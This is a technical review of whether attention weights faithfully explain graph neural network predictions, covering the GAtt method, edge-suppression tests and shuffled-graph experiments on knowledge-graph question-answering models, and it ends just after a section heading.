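In a text model with one attention layer, each weight acts directly on the vector used for the prediction, so there is no equivalent of an edge's distance from the node being classified. Shin and colleagues give an example from a two-layer graph attention network in which an edge leads directly to that node. The edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Its first-layer message must then pass through the node's connection to itself in the second layer, which also has a weight of 0.25, so the message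 counts for only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Adding the edge's second-layer weight gives a total of 0.475, compared with 0.575 for the average of its two weights. An edge one step further away can act only through the first layer. Even with a weight of 0.9, it would count for just 0.225 if its message then crossed an edge with a weight of 0.25.

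## Do the weights predict what happens when an edge is suppressed?

In the original graph attention network, attention weights predict the effect of suppressing an edge fairly well, but only after a calculation that follows them from layer to layer. A plain average of an edge's weights predicts it poorly. In GATv2, both methods poorly predict how much the model's confidence changes. Shin and colleagues found this on seven datasets, using networks with two and three layers.

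### Why averaging over layers goes wrong

Researchers who used attention to explain graph networks usually averaged each edge's weights over all layers and heads. This gives each edge a single score, whichever node's prediction a user asks about. In a large citation network, an edge can have a high score even if it is too far from the paper in question for its messages to reach that paper.

The average also includes weights that cannot affect the prediction for the target node. In a two-layer network, for example, the second-layer weight of an edge into one of the target's neighbours changes that neighbour's final vector, which the network never passes on to the target.

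### Following the weights to the target

Shin and colleagues propose a method called GAtt, which is based on the computation tree, a diagram of all the routes by which information reaches one node. The target node is the root. Its children are the nodes that send it messages in the last layer, including the target itself. Each child's own children are the nodes that send it messages in the layer before, and so on, with one level of branches for each layer.

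In their example, node 27 receives messages from nodes 6, 40 and 75 and from itself, and each has a weight of about 0.25 in the second layer. Node 40 appears three times in the tree, once directly below the root and twice at the bottom, where it sends to itself and to node 27. Node 70 is two steps from the target and appears only at the bottom.

The edge from node 40 to node 27 appears twice because the network uses it in both layers. In the second layer, it leads straight to the root. In the first layer, it brings information to node 27, which then keeps some of it through its connection to itself.

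GAtt multiplies the edge's weight at each appearance by the weights of all the edges between that point and the root, then adds the results. The edge from node 40 to node 27 has weights of 0.9 and 0.25 in the two layers, which gives the score of 0.475 mentioned earlier (1 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9). The average of the two weights is 0.575.

The choice of method can reverse the ranking of two edges. If the edge from node 70 to node 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, averaging the weights across layers would rank it above the edge from node 40 to node 27, but GAtt would give it only 0.225.

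For an edge from $s$ to $t$, a target node $v$ and a network with $L$ layers, the formula is:

$$\phi^{v}_{st} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \alpha^{(m)}_{st} \sum_{p \in P_m(t,v)} \; \prod_{k=m+1}^{L} \alpha^{(k)}_{p}$$

Here $\alpha^{(m)}_{st}$ is the edge's weight in layer $m$. The set $P_m(t,v)$ contains every route from $t$ to $v$ that takes one step in each of the remaining layers, and $\alpha^{(k)}_{p}$ is the weight of route $p$'s step in layer $k$. In the last layer no steps remain, so the edge counts in full if it ends at the target and otherwise doesn't count.

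Drawing the tree for every node would be slow, but matrix multiplication adds up all the routes at once. Let $A^{(m)}$ be a matrix with the weight on the message from $s$ to $t$ in row $t$ and column $s$. Then:

$$\phi^{v}_{st} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vt}\, A^{(m)}_{ts}$$

For $m = L$, the product in brackets is the identity matrix. The calculation needs no training and has no settings to choose. For 10,000 nodes, it was up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer, a method that trains a second network to select important edges.

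In the example, the score of 0.475 means that routes using the edge from node 40 to node 27 have 47.5% of the total weight of all complete routes to the target. That total is 1 because the weights entering each node in a graph attention network add up to 1. If every route carried an equally effective message and the network only added the messages up, silencing the edge in both layers would remove 47.5% of the output.

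In practice, messages differ in how much they affect the output, and GAtt does not account for their length or direction. In a network with one layer, GAtt's values for the edges into the target are the attention weights, so an edge that lowers the answer's score still gets a positive value. In QA-GNN, the weights also can't be interpreted as shares, because those entering a node need not add up to 1.

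### How well the scores predicted the changes

To test GAtt, Shin and colleagues set one edge's attention score to 0 before the softmax, ran the network again and compared the outputs. They then checked whether edges with higher GAtt scores had caused larger changes.

They measured the change in three ways. The first is the fall in the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it originally predicted. The second is the change in negative entropy, which is high when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class. They calculated how each of these correlates with the edge's GAtt score. The third is whether the predicted class changed. For this, they calculated the chance that an edge whose suppression changed the class has a higher GAtt score than an edge whose suppression didn't. Random scores should get about 0.5.

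For two-layer networks, this table shows the correlations with the fall in confidence. The first four datasets are citation networks, and the last three are collections of linked university web pages.

| Dataset | GAT: GAtt | GAT: average | GAT: random | GATv2: GAtt | GATv2: average | GATv2: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
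| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In the original network, GAtt did far better than averaging on every dataset. With a correlation of 0.85, a straight-line fit to the GAtt scores would explain about 72% of the variation in the fall in confidence, compared with about 3% for Cora's average weights, which had a correlation of 0.18. The averages still did better than random scores, so they contained some information.

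GAtt's correlations in the original network were similar with three layers, between 0.69 and 0.87. The correlations for averaging fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on Cora and from 0.16 to 0.06 on Pubmed. This makes sense, because a deeper network has more layers in which a given edge's weight has little or no way to affect the target. The entropy measure gave similar results, with correlations for the two-layer network on Cora of 0.71 for GAtt and 0.15 for averaging.

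In GATv2, GAtt's correlations were mostly close to zero, but GAtt did much better at identifying edges whose suppression changed the predicted class. On Cora, it gave a higher score 96% of the time to an edge that changed the class than to one that didn't, compared with 62% for averaging. On Arxiv, the figures were 90% and 26%, so averaging ranked edges worse than chance.

Some of these GATv2 figures probably depend on very few edges. Random scores got 0.13 for the two-layer network on Pubmed instead of the expected 0.5, which would be very unlikely if more than a handful of edges had changed the predicted class. GAtt's 0.997 on the same network is therefore weak evidence.

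### What an attention score of 0 does

Setting an attention score to 0 doesn't suppress the edge. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, and exp(0) is 1, so the edge still gets a positive weight. Only a score of minus infinity gives an edge a weight of zero.

Changing an edge's score from $e$ to 0 multiplies its weight relative to the other edges at the same node by $\exp(-e)$. An edge with a score of 5 keeps less than 1% of its relative weight, which is almost a deletion. An edge with a score of 0 is unaffected, and an edge with a negative score becomes stronger.

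Suppose three edges with scores of 2, 1 and 0 enter a node. Their messages change the output by 1, 3 and 0 per unit of weight. The table compares several ways of suppressing the first edge.

| Change | Weight on first edge | Weights on other edges | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24, 0.09 | 1.40 |
| Delete the edge | none | 0.73, 0.27 | 2.19 |
| Replace its message with zero | 0.67 | 0.24, 0.09 | 0.73 |
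| Set its attention score to 0 | 0.21 | 0.58, 0.21 | 1.94 |
| Lower all three scores by 3, then set its score to 0 | 0.84 | 0.11, 0.04 | 1.19 |

The last two rows show what happens when all three scores are lowered by the same amount. The attention weights don't change, so the network computes the same output as before. But setting the first score to 0 now raises the edge's weight from 0.67 to 0.84 instead of lowering it to 0.21. This test can therefore give opposite results for two networks that compute the same output.

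The problem could be worse in GATv2. The original network applies LeakyReLU last, so a sum of −5 becomes a score of −1. Setting this score to 0 makes the edge's relative weight 2.7 times as large. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU earlier, so a score can stay at −5, and setting it to 0 makes the relative weight 148 times as large. If many of the trained GATv2 scores were negative, the test often strengthened edges it should have weakened, and if they were close to 0, it hardly changed anything. Either could help explain the low correlations, but so could a real difference in how well the weights describe the two networks. Repeating the test with the edges fully removed from the softmax would help separate these explanations.

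### Are these networks "highly explainable"?

Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable" once the weights are combined properly. Their results on seven datasets support this for the original graph attention network, at least for predicting the effect of weakening an edge. Their correlations for GATv2 don't support it.

GAtt's success in the original network is surprising because it ignores the length and direction of messages. These may have mattered less on the datasets tested. Papers usually cite papers on the same topic, so most messages in a citation network should push the prediction towards the same class. If the messages are also similar in length, the combined weight of the routes is a good estimate of an edge's effect. Linked web pages belong to the same class less often, and GAtt's correlations were somewhat lower for them (0.69 to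 0.81) than for the citation networks (0.78 to 0.88).

GAtt may predict the effect of suppressing an edge less well in question answering. Most of the answer choices given to QA-GNN are wrong, so many edges should have messages that lower a choice's score. GAtt can't distinguish these edges from ones that raise it. A user could therefore see a fact presented as a reason for an answer when it actually lowered that answer's score.

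Some of GAtt's advantage probably comes from distance rather than attention. Edges close to the target generally have larger effects, and GAtt gives them higher scores because they appear more often in the tree and their messages pass through fewer connections. Averaging and random scores both ignore distance. A harder comparison would use GAtt's formula with equal weights at every node. If this did almost as well, the attention weights would add little.

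Shin and colleagues tested two simplified versions of GAtt, one without the preference for edges close to the target and one without the multiplication by later weights. Both did worse on all measures, so GAtt benefits from both parts of its design. These tests don't show how much of that benefit depends on the learned weights.

How faithful attention weights are also depends on how the network was trained. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) compares explanations of graph networks that coordinate groups of agents. Attention gave the most faithful explanations when training had encouraged each node to concentrate its attention on few neighbours. Without such training, GNNExplainer, which learns a separate mask over the edges, did better. Good results for one attention network may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture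 but different training.

### Graphs with a known correct path

Shin and colleagues also used synthetic graphs, in which the researchers know which edges are relevant because they designed the task. In one dataset, Infection, some nodes are infected and the network predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation is the path from that infected node.

For the node in their illustration, GAtt gave high scores to the edges on the correct path, but averaging the same network's attention weights did not make that path stand out. They also report that, across their synthetic benchmarks, GAtt was more accurate than averaging.

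This supports the explanation of how averaging fails, because both methods used the same trained network and the same weights. But the correct path is defined by the task, and the network may not have used it. A correct answer shows that it did only if the path is the only source of the necessary information. If the network could have found the answer another way, recovering the path shows only that the explanation matches what the designers had in mind.

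The path may also leave out edges that the network needs. To predict that an infected node is two steps away, the network needs evidence both that this node is infected and that none of the direct neighbours is. The edges from those neighbours provide evidence even though they are not on the path. An explanation that includes them could therefore score lower even if it is faithful.

### When suppression creates an unfamiliar graph

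Deleting edges can produce a graph unlike any in the network's training data. The output may then change because the network performs badly on unfamiliar graphs, not because the deleted edges mattered. This objection to deletion tests is strongest when a researcher removes most of the graph. Removing even one bond from a molecule may leave something that could not exist, while removing one fact from a retrieved subgraph usually leaves an ordinary graph.

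*GInX-Eval* (2023) illustrates the problem using molecules that a network classifies as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers kept only the edges that an explanation ranked as important. The network's internal vectors for these fragments of toxic molecules were more similar to its vectors for non-toxic molecules. If the network then changes its prediction, it's hard to tell whether the explanation chose the wrong edges or the network misjudged an unusual fragment.

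Shin and colleagues weakened edges instead of deleting them. All the nodes and edges stay in the graph, every attention weight is still positive, and the weights entering each node still add up to 1, so the network gets an input closer to those it was trained on. But the test then measures the effect of a partial change, which varies from edge to edge and can even strengthen an edge whose attention score was negative.

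*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposes randomly deleting each edge in an explanation with a set probability, which keeps the altered graphs closer to the original. The method is more useful for judging a whole explanation than for measuring the effect of one edge.

*GInX-Eval* instead retrains the network on the altered graphs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But retraining produces a different network, which might learn to use edges that the original ignored. The result is better evidence about which edges are useful for the task than about which edges the original network relied on.

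Even without unfamiliar graphs, researchers have to decide what removing an edge means. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares deleting an edge with keeping it and replacing its message with zero. Deletion makes the network recalculate the attention weights, so the remaining messages get stronger. Zeroing the message leaves the other weights unchanged. In the three-edge example above, deleting the first edge raises the output from 1.40 to 2.19, while zeroing its message lowers the output to 0.73. The edge therefore seems to oppose the prediction under deletion and support it under zeroing.

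Silencing also creates an unfamiliar situation because, with one message replaced by zero, the weights on the remaining messages no longer add up to 1. Di Mauro and colleagues acknowledge that silencing can produce internal computations absent from training, and they don't regard either method as correct for every purpose. Deletion suits a user who wants to know what the model would have answered without a fact, while silencing suits one who wants to know what the message contributed with everything else left in place.

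To see whether the choice matters in practice, they ranked edges once with each kind of removal. They then tested both rankings with both kinds of removal and recorded how far the output fell as they removed the top-ranked edges. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network type they tested, each ranking produced the larger fall under the kind of removal used to create it. A researcher could therefore make either ranking look more faithful by choosing the test.

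Only three of the 11 combinations used GATv2, all with molecular data, and the other eight used graph convolutional networks. The rankings came from gradients, not attention weights. The results still matter for attention because GATv2 recalculates its weights after a deletion. Researchers who claim that edges with high attention weights are important need to specify which kind of removal they used.

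As a check, Di Mauro and colleagues included a network that adds up its messages without weighting them. In that network, deleting an edge should have exactly the same effect as silencing its message, and the outputs differed by less than 0.00001.

They also point out that an undirected connection consists of two directed edges, so removing one leaves a route in the other direction. When they ranked and removed both directions together, each ranking did better under its own kind of removal in all 11 combinations, up from nine. Developers who add a reversed copy of every fact also have to choose whether to remove one edge or both. Deleting only the edge from *basement* to *building* leaves the fact in the graph, because the reversed edge still connects the two nodes.

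### Attention and influence in electricity forecasts

Campagne and colleagues compared attention weights with measured influence in their networks for forecasting French electricity demand. In one of their graphs, ten of the 12 regions were connected to all the others. In the original graph attention network, those ten had identical attention weights to within 0.00000004 on every test day. The trained network thus showed what Brody and colleagues had proved, that the ranking of senders is the same for every receiver.

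Brittany and Occitanie are both among the ten, so a message from any given region had the same weight in both. In this architecture, the content of a message depends only on its sender, so the ten regions received the same combined message. Their forecasts could differ only because each region also kept its own information. A map of the attention weights would contain no information specific to any of the ten, even though it would seem to show how each region depends on its neighbours.

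Campagne and colleagues then gave the network a measure of how similar each pair of regions' demand was. The attention weights now varied between pairs and closely followed the similarity measure, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The forecasts did not improve. The average size of the errors was 1,157 megawatts with the similarities and 1,155 without them. The two versions forecast demand about equally well but would produce very different maps of which connections matter. The map from the version with similarities would mostly repeat numbers the researchers had supplied.

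A separate experiment used GATv2 on a graph that connected only nearby regions. For 24 edges, the researchers compared the attention weight with the effect of occlusion, which replaces the sending region's inputs with their yearly average. They adjusted both measures for the number of neighbours and averaged them over three training runs.

The rank correlation between attention and influence was 0.69, so neighbours with larger weights generally had larger effects. The correlation ranged from 0.26 in winter to 0.81 in summer, so in winter the weights were only a weak guide to which neighbours mattered.

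The weights were also much more stable between training runs than the influence they were supposed to indicate. Rank correlations between runs were 0.93 to 0.97 for attention but 0.03 to 0.89 for influence. If two influence rankings have a correlation of only 0.03, they can't both correlate above about 0.72 with the same attention ranking. The weights must therefore have been a mediocre guide to influence in at least one of those two runs, even though they were almost the same in both. So if the same edges get heavy weights each time a model is trained, that is not good evidence that those edges drive its predictions.

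Occlusion differs slightly from suppressing an edge because it changes what a region sends along all its edges, so it also captures influence that reaches another region indirectly. This indirect influence was small in this network, since occluding a region two steps away changed a forecast by only about 10 megawatts. The effect of occlusion also depends on how much the inputs vary. If a region's inputs are usually close to their yearly average, replacing them with that average will change the forecast little, even if the network relies on the connection.

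## Does the answer depend on the graph at all?

Even a perfect account of a graph encoder can explain little about why a question-answering model chose its answer. In the networks that Shin and colleagues tested, the graph network's output was the prediction, but QA-GNN and MHGRN also have a text encoder that sends its output straight to the final scorer and can answer many questions by itself. Experiments with wrong, altered and missing graphs suggest that these models often didn't need the facts in the graph, although in one experiment, changing the facts removed MHGRN's whole advantage on CommonsenseQA.

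### Two ways around the graph

Suppose a scorer adds a number from the text encoder to a number from the graph encoder. "Office building" gets 4 from the text encoder and 0.5 from the graph encoder, and the runner-up gets 1 and 0.7. The model answers "office building" by 4.5 to 1.7, although the graph encoder scored the runner-up slightly higher. A developer could calculate exactly how much each edge contributed to the 0.5, and that would still not explain the answer. QA-GNN's scorer is a neural network that can combine its inputs in more complicated ways, but it also receives the text encoder's vector directly, so the text encoder can determine its answer too.

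Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, argue that explanations extracted from such a graph encoder are necessarily incomplete. For example, the text encoder may have learned from its training text that basements are in buildings, and no edge in the graph would show that the model used this knowledge.

The text encoder also influences the graph encoder, in different ways in QA-GNN and MHGRN. In QA-GNN, the context node gets a vector from the text encoder. If that vector already contains the answer, messages can carry the answer through the graph, and the attention weights on those messages won't show this. In MHGRN, the text affects only how much weight each path gets, so Aglionby and Teufel think a graph explanation can reflect any reasoning the text encoder contributes, provided the scorer doesn't also receive the text vector.

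A large attention weight on a path is probably not reliable evidence that the answer depends on what the graph contains. Suppose each answer choice's subgraph has one path that raises the score by 1 per unit of weight and another that lowers it by 1. If the text encoder has already identified the answer, the network could give the first path 0.9 of the weight for that choice and 0.1 for the others, with the rest going to the second path. The chosen answer would then score 0.8 and the others −0.8, whatever the paths were about. An interface that displays the weights would present the heavily weighted path as the reason for an answer that came from the text encoder.

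### Giving each question the wrong graph

To measure how much the graph encoder contributes, Aglionby and Teufel shuffled the retrieved subgraphs across questions, so that a question about elevators might come with facts about crabs. If the models' answers depended mostly on the graph encoder, irrelevant facts should reduce accuracy to chance. They trained QA-GNN and MHGRN with the right graphs and with shuffled ones, using ten random seeds for each condition.

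They then repeated the experiment, first removing the text encoder's vector from the final scorer, then also freezing the text encoder so that training could not adapt it to the task. The frozen encoder still represented the question, but its vectors alone gave accuracy only just above chance.

The table shows the average percentage of test questions answered correctly. OpenBookQA has 5,957 elementary science questions with four answer choices each. Random guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five choices, and 25% on OpenBookQA.

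| Model and design | CommonsenseQA, right graphs | CommonsenseQA, shuffled | OpenBookQA, right graphs | OpenBookQA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, unmodified | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| QA-GNN, no text vector in scorer | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
| MHGRN, unmodified | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| MHGRN, no text vector in scorer | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
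| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

Shuffling the graphs made no significant difference to the unmodified models. With the wrong graphs, QA-GNN lost about half a point on CommonsenseQA and did slightly better on OpenBookQA. Given the spread between seeds, the true benefit of the right graphs could be as high as about 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.5 on OpenBookQA. The facts may therefore have helped a little, but the design can reach nearly the same accuracy without them.

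With the text vector removed from the scorer, QA-GNN still answered 60.68% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly when given irrelevant facts, three times the rate for guessing. This is probably because the context node still carries the text encoder's output into the graph encoder. The edges with the highest attention weights in this model would connect facts unrelated to the question, even though the model would usually answer correctly.

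With shuffled graphs, QA-GNN's accuracy fell to chance only when the text encoder was also frozen. With the right graphs, this version scored 11 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 15 points higher on OpenBookQA, so the graphs contain useful information and QA-GNN can learn to use it. Aglionby and Teufel regard this version as the best candidate for faithful graph explanations, but it is 40 points less accurate than the original on CommonsenseQA. They leave open how to get faithful explanations at reasonable accuracy.

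MHGRN behaved differently because its text encoder can influence the graph encoder only through the weights. Removing the text vector from the scorer was enough to lower its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 69.71% to 24.66%, and then freezing the text encoder changed almost nothing. Aglionby and Teufel call 24.66% near chance because they use 25% as the chance level for both datasets. The correct level for CommonsenseQA is 20%, so the right graphs gave MHGRN a small but clear benefit. Aglionby and Teufel suspect that the CommonsenseQA subgraphs contain little useful information, but QA-GNN reached 30.46%, which suggests that the subgraphs contain more than MHGRN extracted.

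With the text encoder frozen, MHGRN's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 31.96% to 36.00% when the graphs were shuffled. The standard deviations between seeds were 13 and 10 points, so the rise could easily be noise. But 36% is well above chance, even though the model was given irrelevant facts and its scorer received no text vector. In some runs, information about the question probably reached the score through the path weights alone, much as in the two-path example.

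### What retraining can hide

Aglionby and Teufel trained a new model for each condition, so their results show what each design can do without. A model trained on shuffled graphs can learn to ignore them and rely on its text encoder, while a model trained on the right graphs may still use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform attention had the same limitation. So the score of 69.72% doesn't prove that the QA-GNN models trained on the right graphs ignored their facts, but it does mean that a developer can't cite QA-GNN's accuracy as evidence that the displayed facts produced its answers.

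Aglionby and Teufel also consider explanations more faithful when the model's accuracy with shuffled graphs is closer to chance. A fall to chance shows that the model needs the right graph, but it could be using only a few nodes or the number of edges. They did not test whether attention selects the edges that matter within the graph encoder, and they doubt that it does.

Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, disconnected the text encoder from trained models and, without retraining, counted how often the rest of each model gave the same answer as the full model. Random guesses would match the full model's answer 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 25% on OpenBookQA.

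| Model | Agreement on CommonsenseQA | Agreement on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| GreaseLM | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| MHGRN | 51.0% | 73.0% |

Zhai and Zubiaga's text also gives 75.7% for QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA. However, the improvement they report from a new training method that makes the graph encoder agree with the full model matches the 39.8% in the table.

Without its text encoder, QA-GNN would therefore have answered about 60% of the CommonsenseQA questions differently. An explanation drawn only from its graph encoder can hardly account for the full model's answers to those questions. However, the models were always trained with text information, so removing it gave them an unfamiliar input. Some of the disagreement may come from that rather than from the graph encoder's small role.

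The high agreement for MHGRN fits Aglionby and Teufel's view that its design is better suited to faithful explanations. GreaseLM was at least as good as QA-GNN by this measure, although they expected it to be worse because it mixes the two encoders more thoroughly.

### Altering every fact in a trained model

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained models on the original knowledge graph, froze them and then altered every edge. In one version they swapped relations between randomly chosen edges, and in another they replaced each relation with the one a separate model scored as least plausible. They also rewired edges to new entities and, in the most drastic case, deleted all but ten edges.

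Raman and colleagues also trained a policy to choose which implausible relation to put on each edge. They rewarded the policy when the frozen model's predictions stayed close to the correct answers, which pushed it toward false graphs on which the model still did well.

The table shows MHGRN's accuracy, averaged over three runs with BERT-Base as the text encoder. BERT-Base is a smaller language model than the one Aglionby and Teufel used.

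| Graph given to MHGRN | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped between edges | 53.42 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced with the least plausible | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| Edges rewired | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by the learned policy | 55.52 | 67.70 |
| Graph encoder's output replaced with zeros | 53.99 | 66.40 |
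| Text encoder alone, with no graph | 53.41 | 62.00 |

On OpenBookQA, MHGRN hardly needed the graph's facts, since deleting nearly the whole graph lowered its score by only 0.4 points. Even when Raman and colleagues replaced the graph encoder's output with zeros, MHGRN still scored 4.4 points above the text encoder alone, compared with 6 points normally. Those 4.4 points can't have come from facts the model received when answering. Perhaps training alongside a graph encoder gave the text encoder or the scorer better parameters. On this dataset, a path with high attention will seldom have changed the model's answer.

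On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all four simple alterations eliminated the 3.8-point gain from the graph. Even swapping only the relations eliminated it, so the trained model benefited from having the right labels on its edges. Raman and colleagues emphasise that a graph can be changed extensively with little or no effect on performance, but on CommonsenseQA this is at best true of the learned alteration, which still lowered MHGRN's score by 1.7 points, or 44% of its gain.

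The learned alteration shows that MHGRN can do fairly well on some false graphs. Like Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights, it doesn't show that a model's answers are independent of what the search changed. But it undermines a literal reading of the rationales. The alteration could change (child, AtLocation, classroom) into (child, NotDesires, classroom) while leaving the two concepts connected. If MHGRN gives the same answer either way, that answer didn't depend on the fact that children are found in classrooms, even if the connection between the two nodes mattered. Graph Soft Counter, a later model that mainly counts edges, is a much more extreme example of this possibility.

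A frozen model can also lose accuracy because deleting edges leaves it with a graph unlike those it was trained on. With all but ten edges deleted, MHGRN did 2.4 points worse on CommonsenseQA than the text encoder alone. Losing useful facts should at most have removed the benefit of the graph, so some of the drop probably came from the model handling an unfamiliar graph badly.

Aglionby and Teufel found no significant loss for MHGRN on CommonsenseQA when it was trained with bad graphs, while Raman and colleagues found that simple alterations to the graphs given to a frozen model removed its whole gain. These results are compatible, because a model can adapt to bad graphs during training but not once it is frozen. Aglionby and Teufel also used a much stronger text encoder, RoBERTa-large, so a graph had less to add. RoBERTa-large alone scored 68.7% in Yasunaga and colleagues' experiments, compared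 with 53.4% for BERT-Base in Raman and colleagues' study.

Raman and colleagues also tested systems that recommend films and music. They scored the rankings on a scale where 50 is random and 100 means that every item a user engaged with ranks above every other item. For films, RippleNet scored 97.46 with the original graph and the same when the relation labels were swapped. Its score fell to 93.42 with rewired edges and 91.30 with no graph, so it relied on the connections but not on their labels. KGCN scored 96.62 with the original graph and 96.21 when each item's neighbours were random. A list of the neighbours with the highest attention would look specific to the recommended film, even though KGCN ranked films almost as well with random neighbours.

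### What people thought of the paths

Raman and colleagues also had three people rate the paths that MHGRN's attention selected. They sampled 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and extracted the path with the highest attention for each answer choice. The raters judged, on scales from 0 to 1, whether each path made sense ("readability") and whether it was relevant to the question and answer ("usability"). Average readability was 0.360 on CommonsenseQA and 0.357 on OpenBookQA, while average usability was 0.081 and 0.111, respectively.

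One of the better paths ran from *print* to *handwritten* by the relation Antonym. The question was about someone who chose not to print his cards because he wanted them to be more personal. Most paths were much less convincing. Attention-based rationales may therefore be less plausible in practice than the neat examples in papers about these models suggest.

The ratings are rough, since the raters' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.19, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters also scored paths for wrong answer choices. If they considered only paths for the correct choice relevant, the average usability on CommonsenseQA could not have exceeded 0.2, which would make 0.081 look less bad.

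Paths from the graph with the learned alteration got almost the same readability rating on CommonsenseQA (0.353) and a slightly higher usability rating (0.115). On OpenBookQA, their readability rating was clearly lower, at 0.199. Raman and colleagues suggest that people noticed less difference on CommonsenseQA because its questions were built from ConceptNet, so even altered paths overlap with the questions.

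They conclude that MHGRN successfully used paths that people could not. But a correct answer doesn't show that MHGRN used the path, since the text encoder alone got more than half of the questions right. The low ratings are evidence that the paths are implausible to people, but they don't measure whether the paths faithfully reflect how MHGRN reached its answers.

### How much the 4.7-point gain proves

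The main evidence that QA-GNN uses its graph is that it is more accurate than its text encoder alone. In 2021, Yasunaga and colleagues reported a gain of 4.7 points on CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 64.80% to 67.80%, but the reported spreads were 2.4 and 2.8 points. With a text encoder that also received relevant science facts as text, it rose from 78.40% to 82.77%. On questions from practice tests for the US medical licensing exams, it rose only from 37.2% to 38.0%.

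These comparisons add the whole graph component at once, so they don't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the added parameters and the extra processing of the question through the context node. Aglionby and Teufel separated these effects by shuffling the graphs. On the CommonsenseQA development questions, their QA-GNN scored 76.11% with the right graphs and 75.82% with the wrong ones. In Yasunaga and colleagues' experiments, the text encoder alone scored 73.07% on the development questions, so most of the apparent gain remained even with irrelevant facts.

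This comparison combines two studies, so differences in training could account for part of the result. Aglionby and Teufel did not report a model with only a text encoder. Their QA-GNN reached only 70.26% on the test questions, about 3 points below the original result. This shortfall makes the 4.7-point gain less certain.

QA-GNN gained 4.6 points on questions with negation words, much more than MHGRN did but about the same as its own gain on all questions, so the negation result may not be stronger evidence for the graph. Without the edges between the context node and the other nodes, QA-GNN lost most of its gain on negated questions but kept a gain of 2.8 points overall. Those edges also pass the text encoder's vector through more of the network, so the improvement might have come from that extra processing. Testing the negated questions with shuffled graphs would show whether the graph's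 facts were necessary.

In a pilot study, Yasunaga and colleagues gave QA-GNN a task that depends more directly on the graph. The model had to answer logical queries, some with negation or several steps, about the facts in a knowledge graph. Its top three answers included a correct one 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a language model alone. This is good evidence that the architecture can use a graph when the task requires it, but everyday questions may not require it.

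Even if the facts had produced the whole 4.7-point gain, most rationales for correct answers would probably concern questions that could be answered without the facts. Given the two models' overall accuracies, the text encoder alone must have been right on between 57% and 94% of the questions that QA-GNN answered correctly. QA-GNN might still have used the graph on any of those questions, but we can't tell from overall accuracy whether it did.

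### The same problem in newer models

Newer systems often feed a graph encoder's output into a large language model. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar et al., 2025) compared such systems with language models that received a trained vector in place of the encoder's output. The vector was the same for every input, so it contained no information about any particular graph.

With the language model Llama3-8B, accuracy on Arxiv, a dataset of research papers, was 75.5% with one of the graph encoders and 76.0% without it. On three other datasets, the graph encoder added 0.9 to 1.8 points. But on two citation networks, removing it reduced accuracy much more, from 86.7% to 28.7% on Cora and from 53.2% to 18.2% on CiteSeer. On these two datasets, a linear classifier using the graph encoder's output did nearly as well as the whole system, so the language model added little.

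The same architecture can therefore depend on its graph encoder almost entirely or hardly at all. A developer who wants to present edges as reasons for a model's decisions has to check how much the model depends on the encoder for each dataset. Petkar and colleagues trained each version separately, so their results, like Aglionby and Teufel's, show which parts a design can do without.

They also wrote questions about fictional subway networks, such as which route between two stations is shortest. On the questions that required reasoning, systems with graph encoders did no better than those without. Here the systems also received the graph as text, so the result suggests that the encoder was unnecessary, but not that the facts in the graph were. Attention weights inside the encoder would not reflect anything the language model got from the text.

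*The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) compares language models generating scientific hypotheses when given real, random or shuffled graphs. The choice of language model explained more of the variation than the choice of graph on all three reported measures (0.163 versus 0.029 on one of them). This is weak evidence about how much any particular model uses its graph, because a more varied set of language models would raise the figure for model choice even if each model used its graph just as much.

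### Checking whether the answer follows the graph

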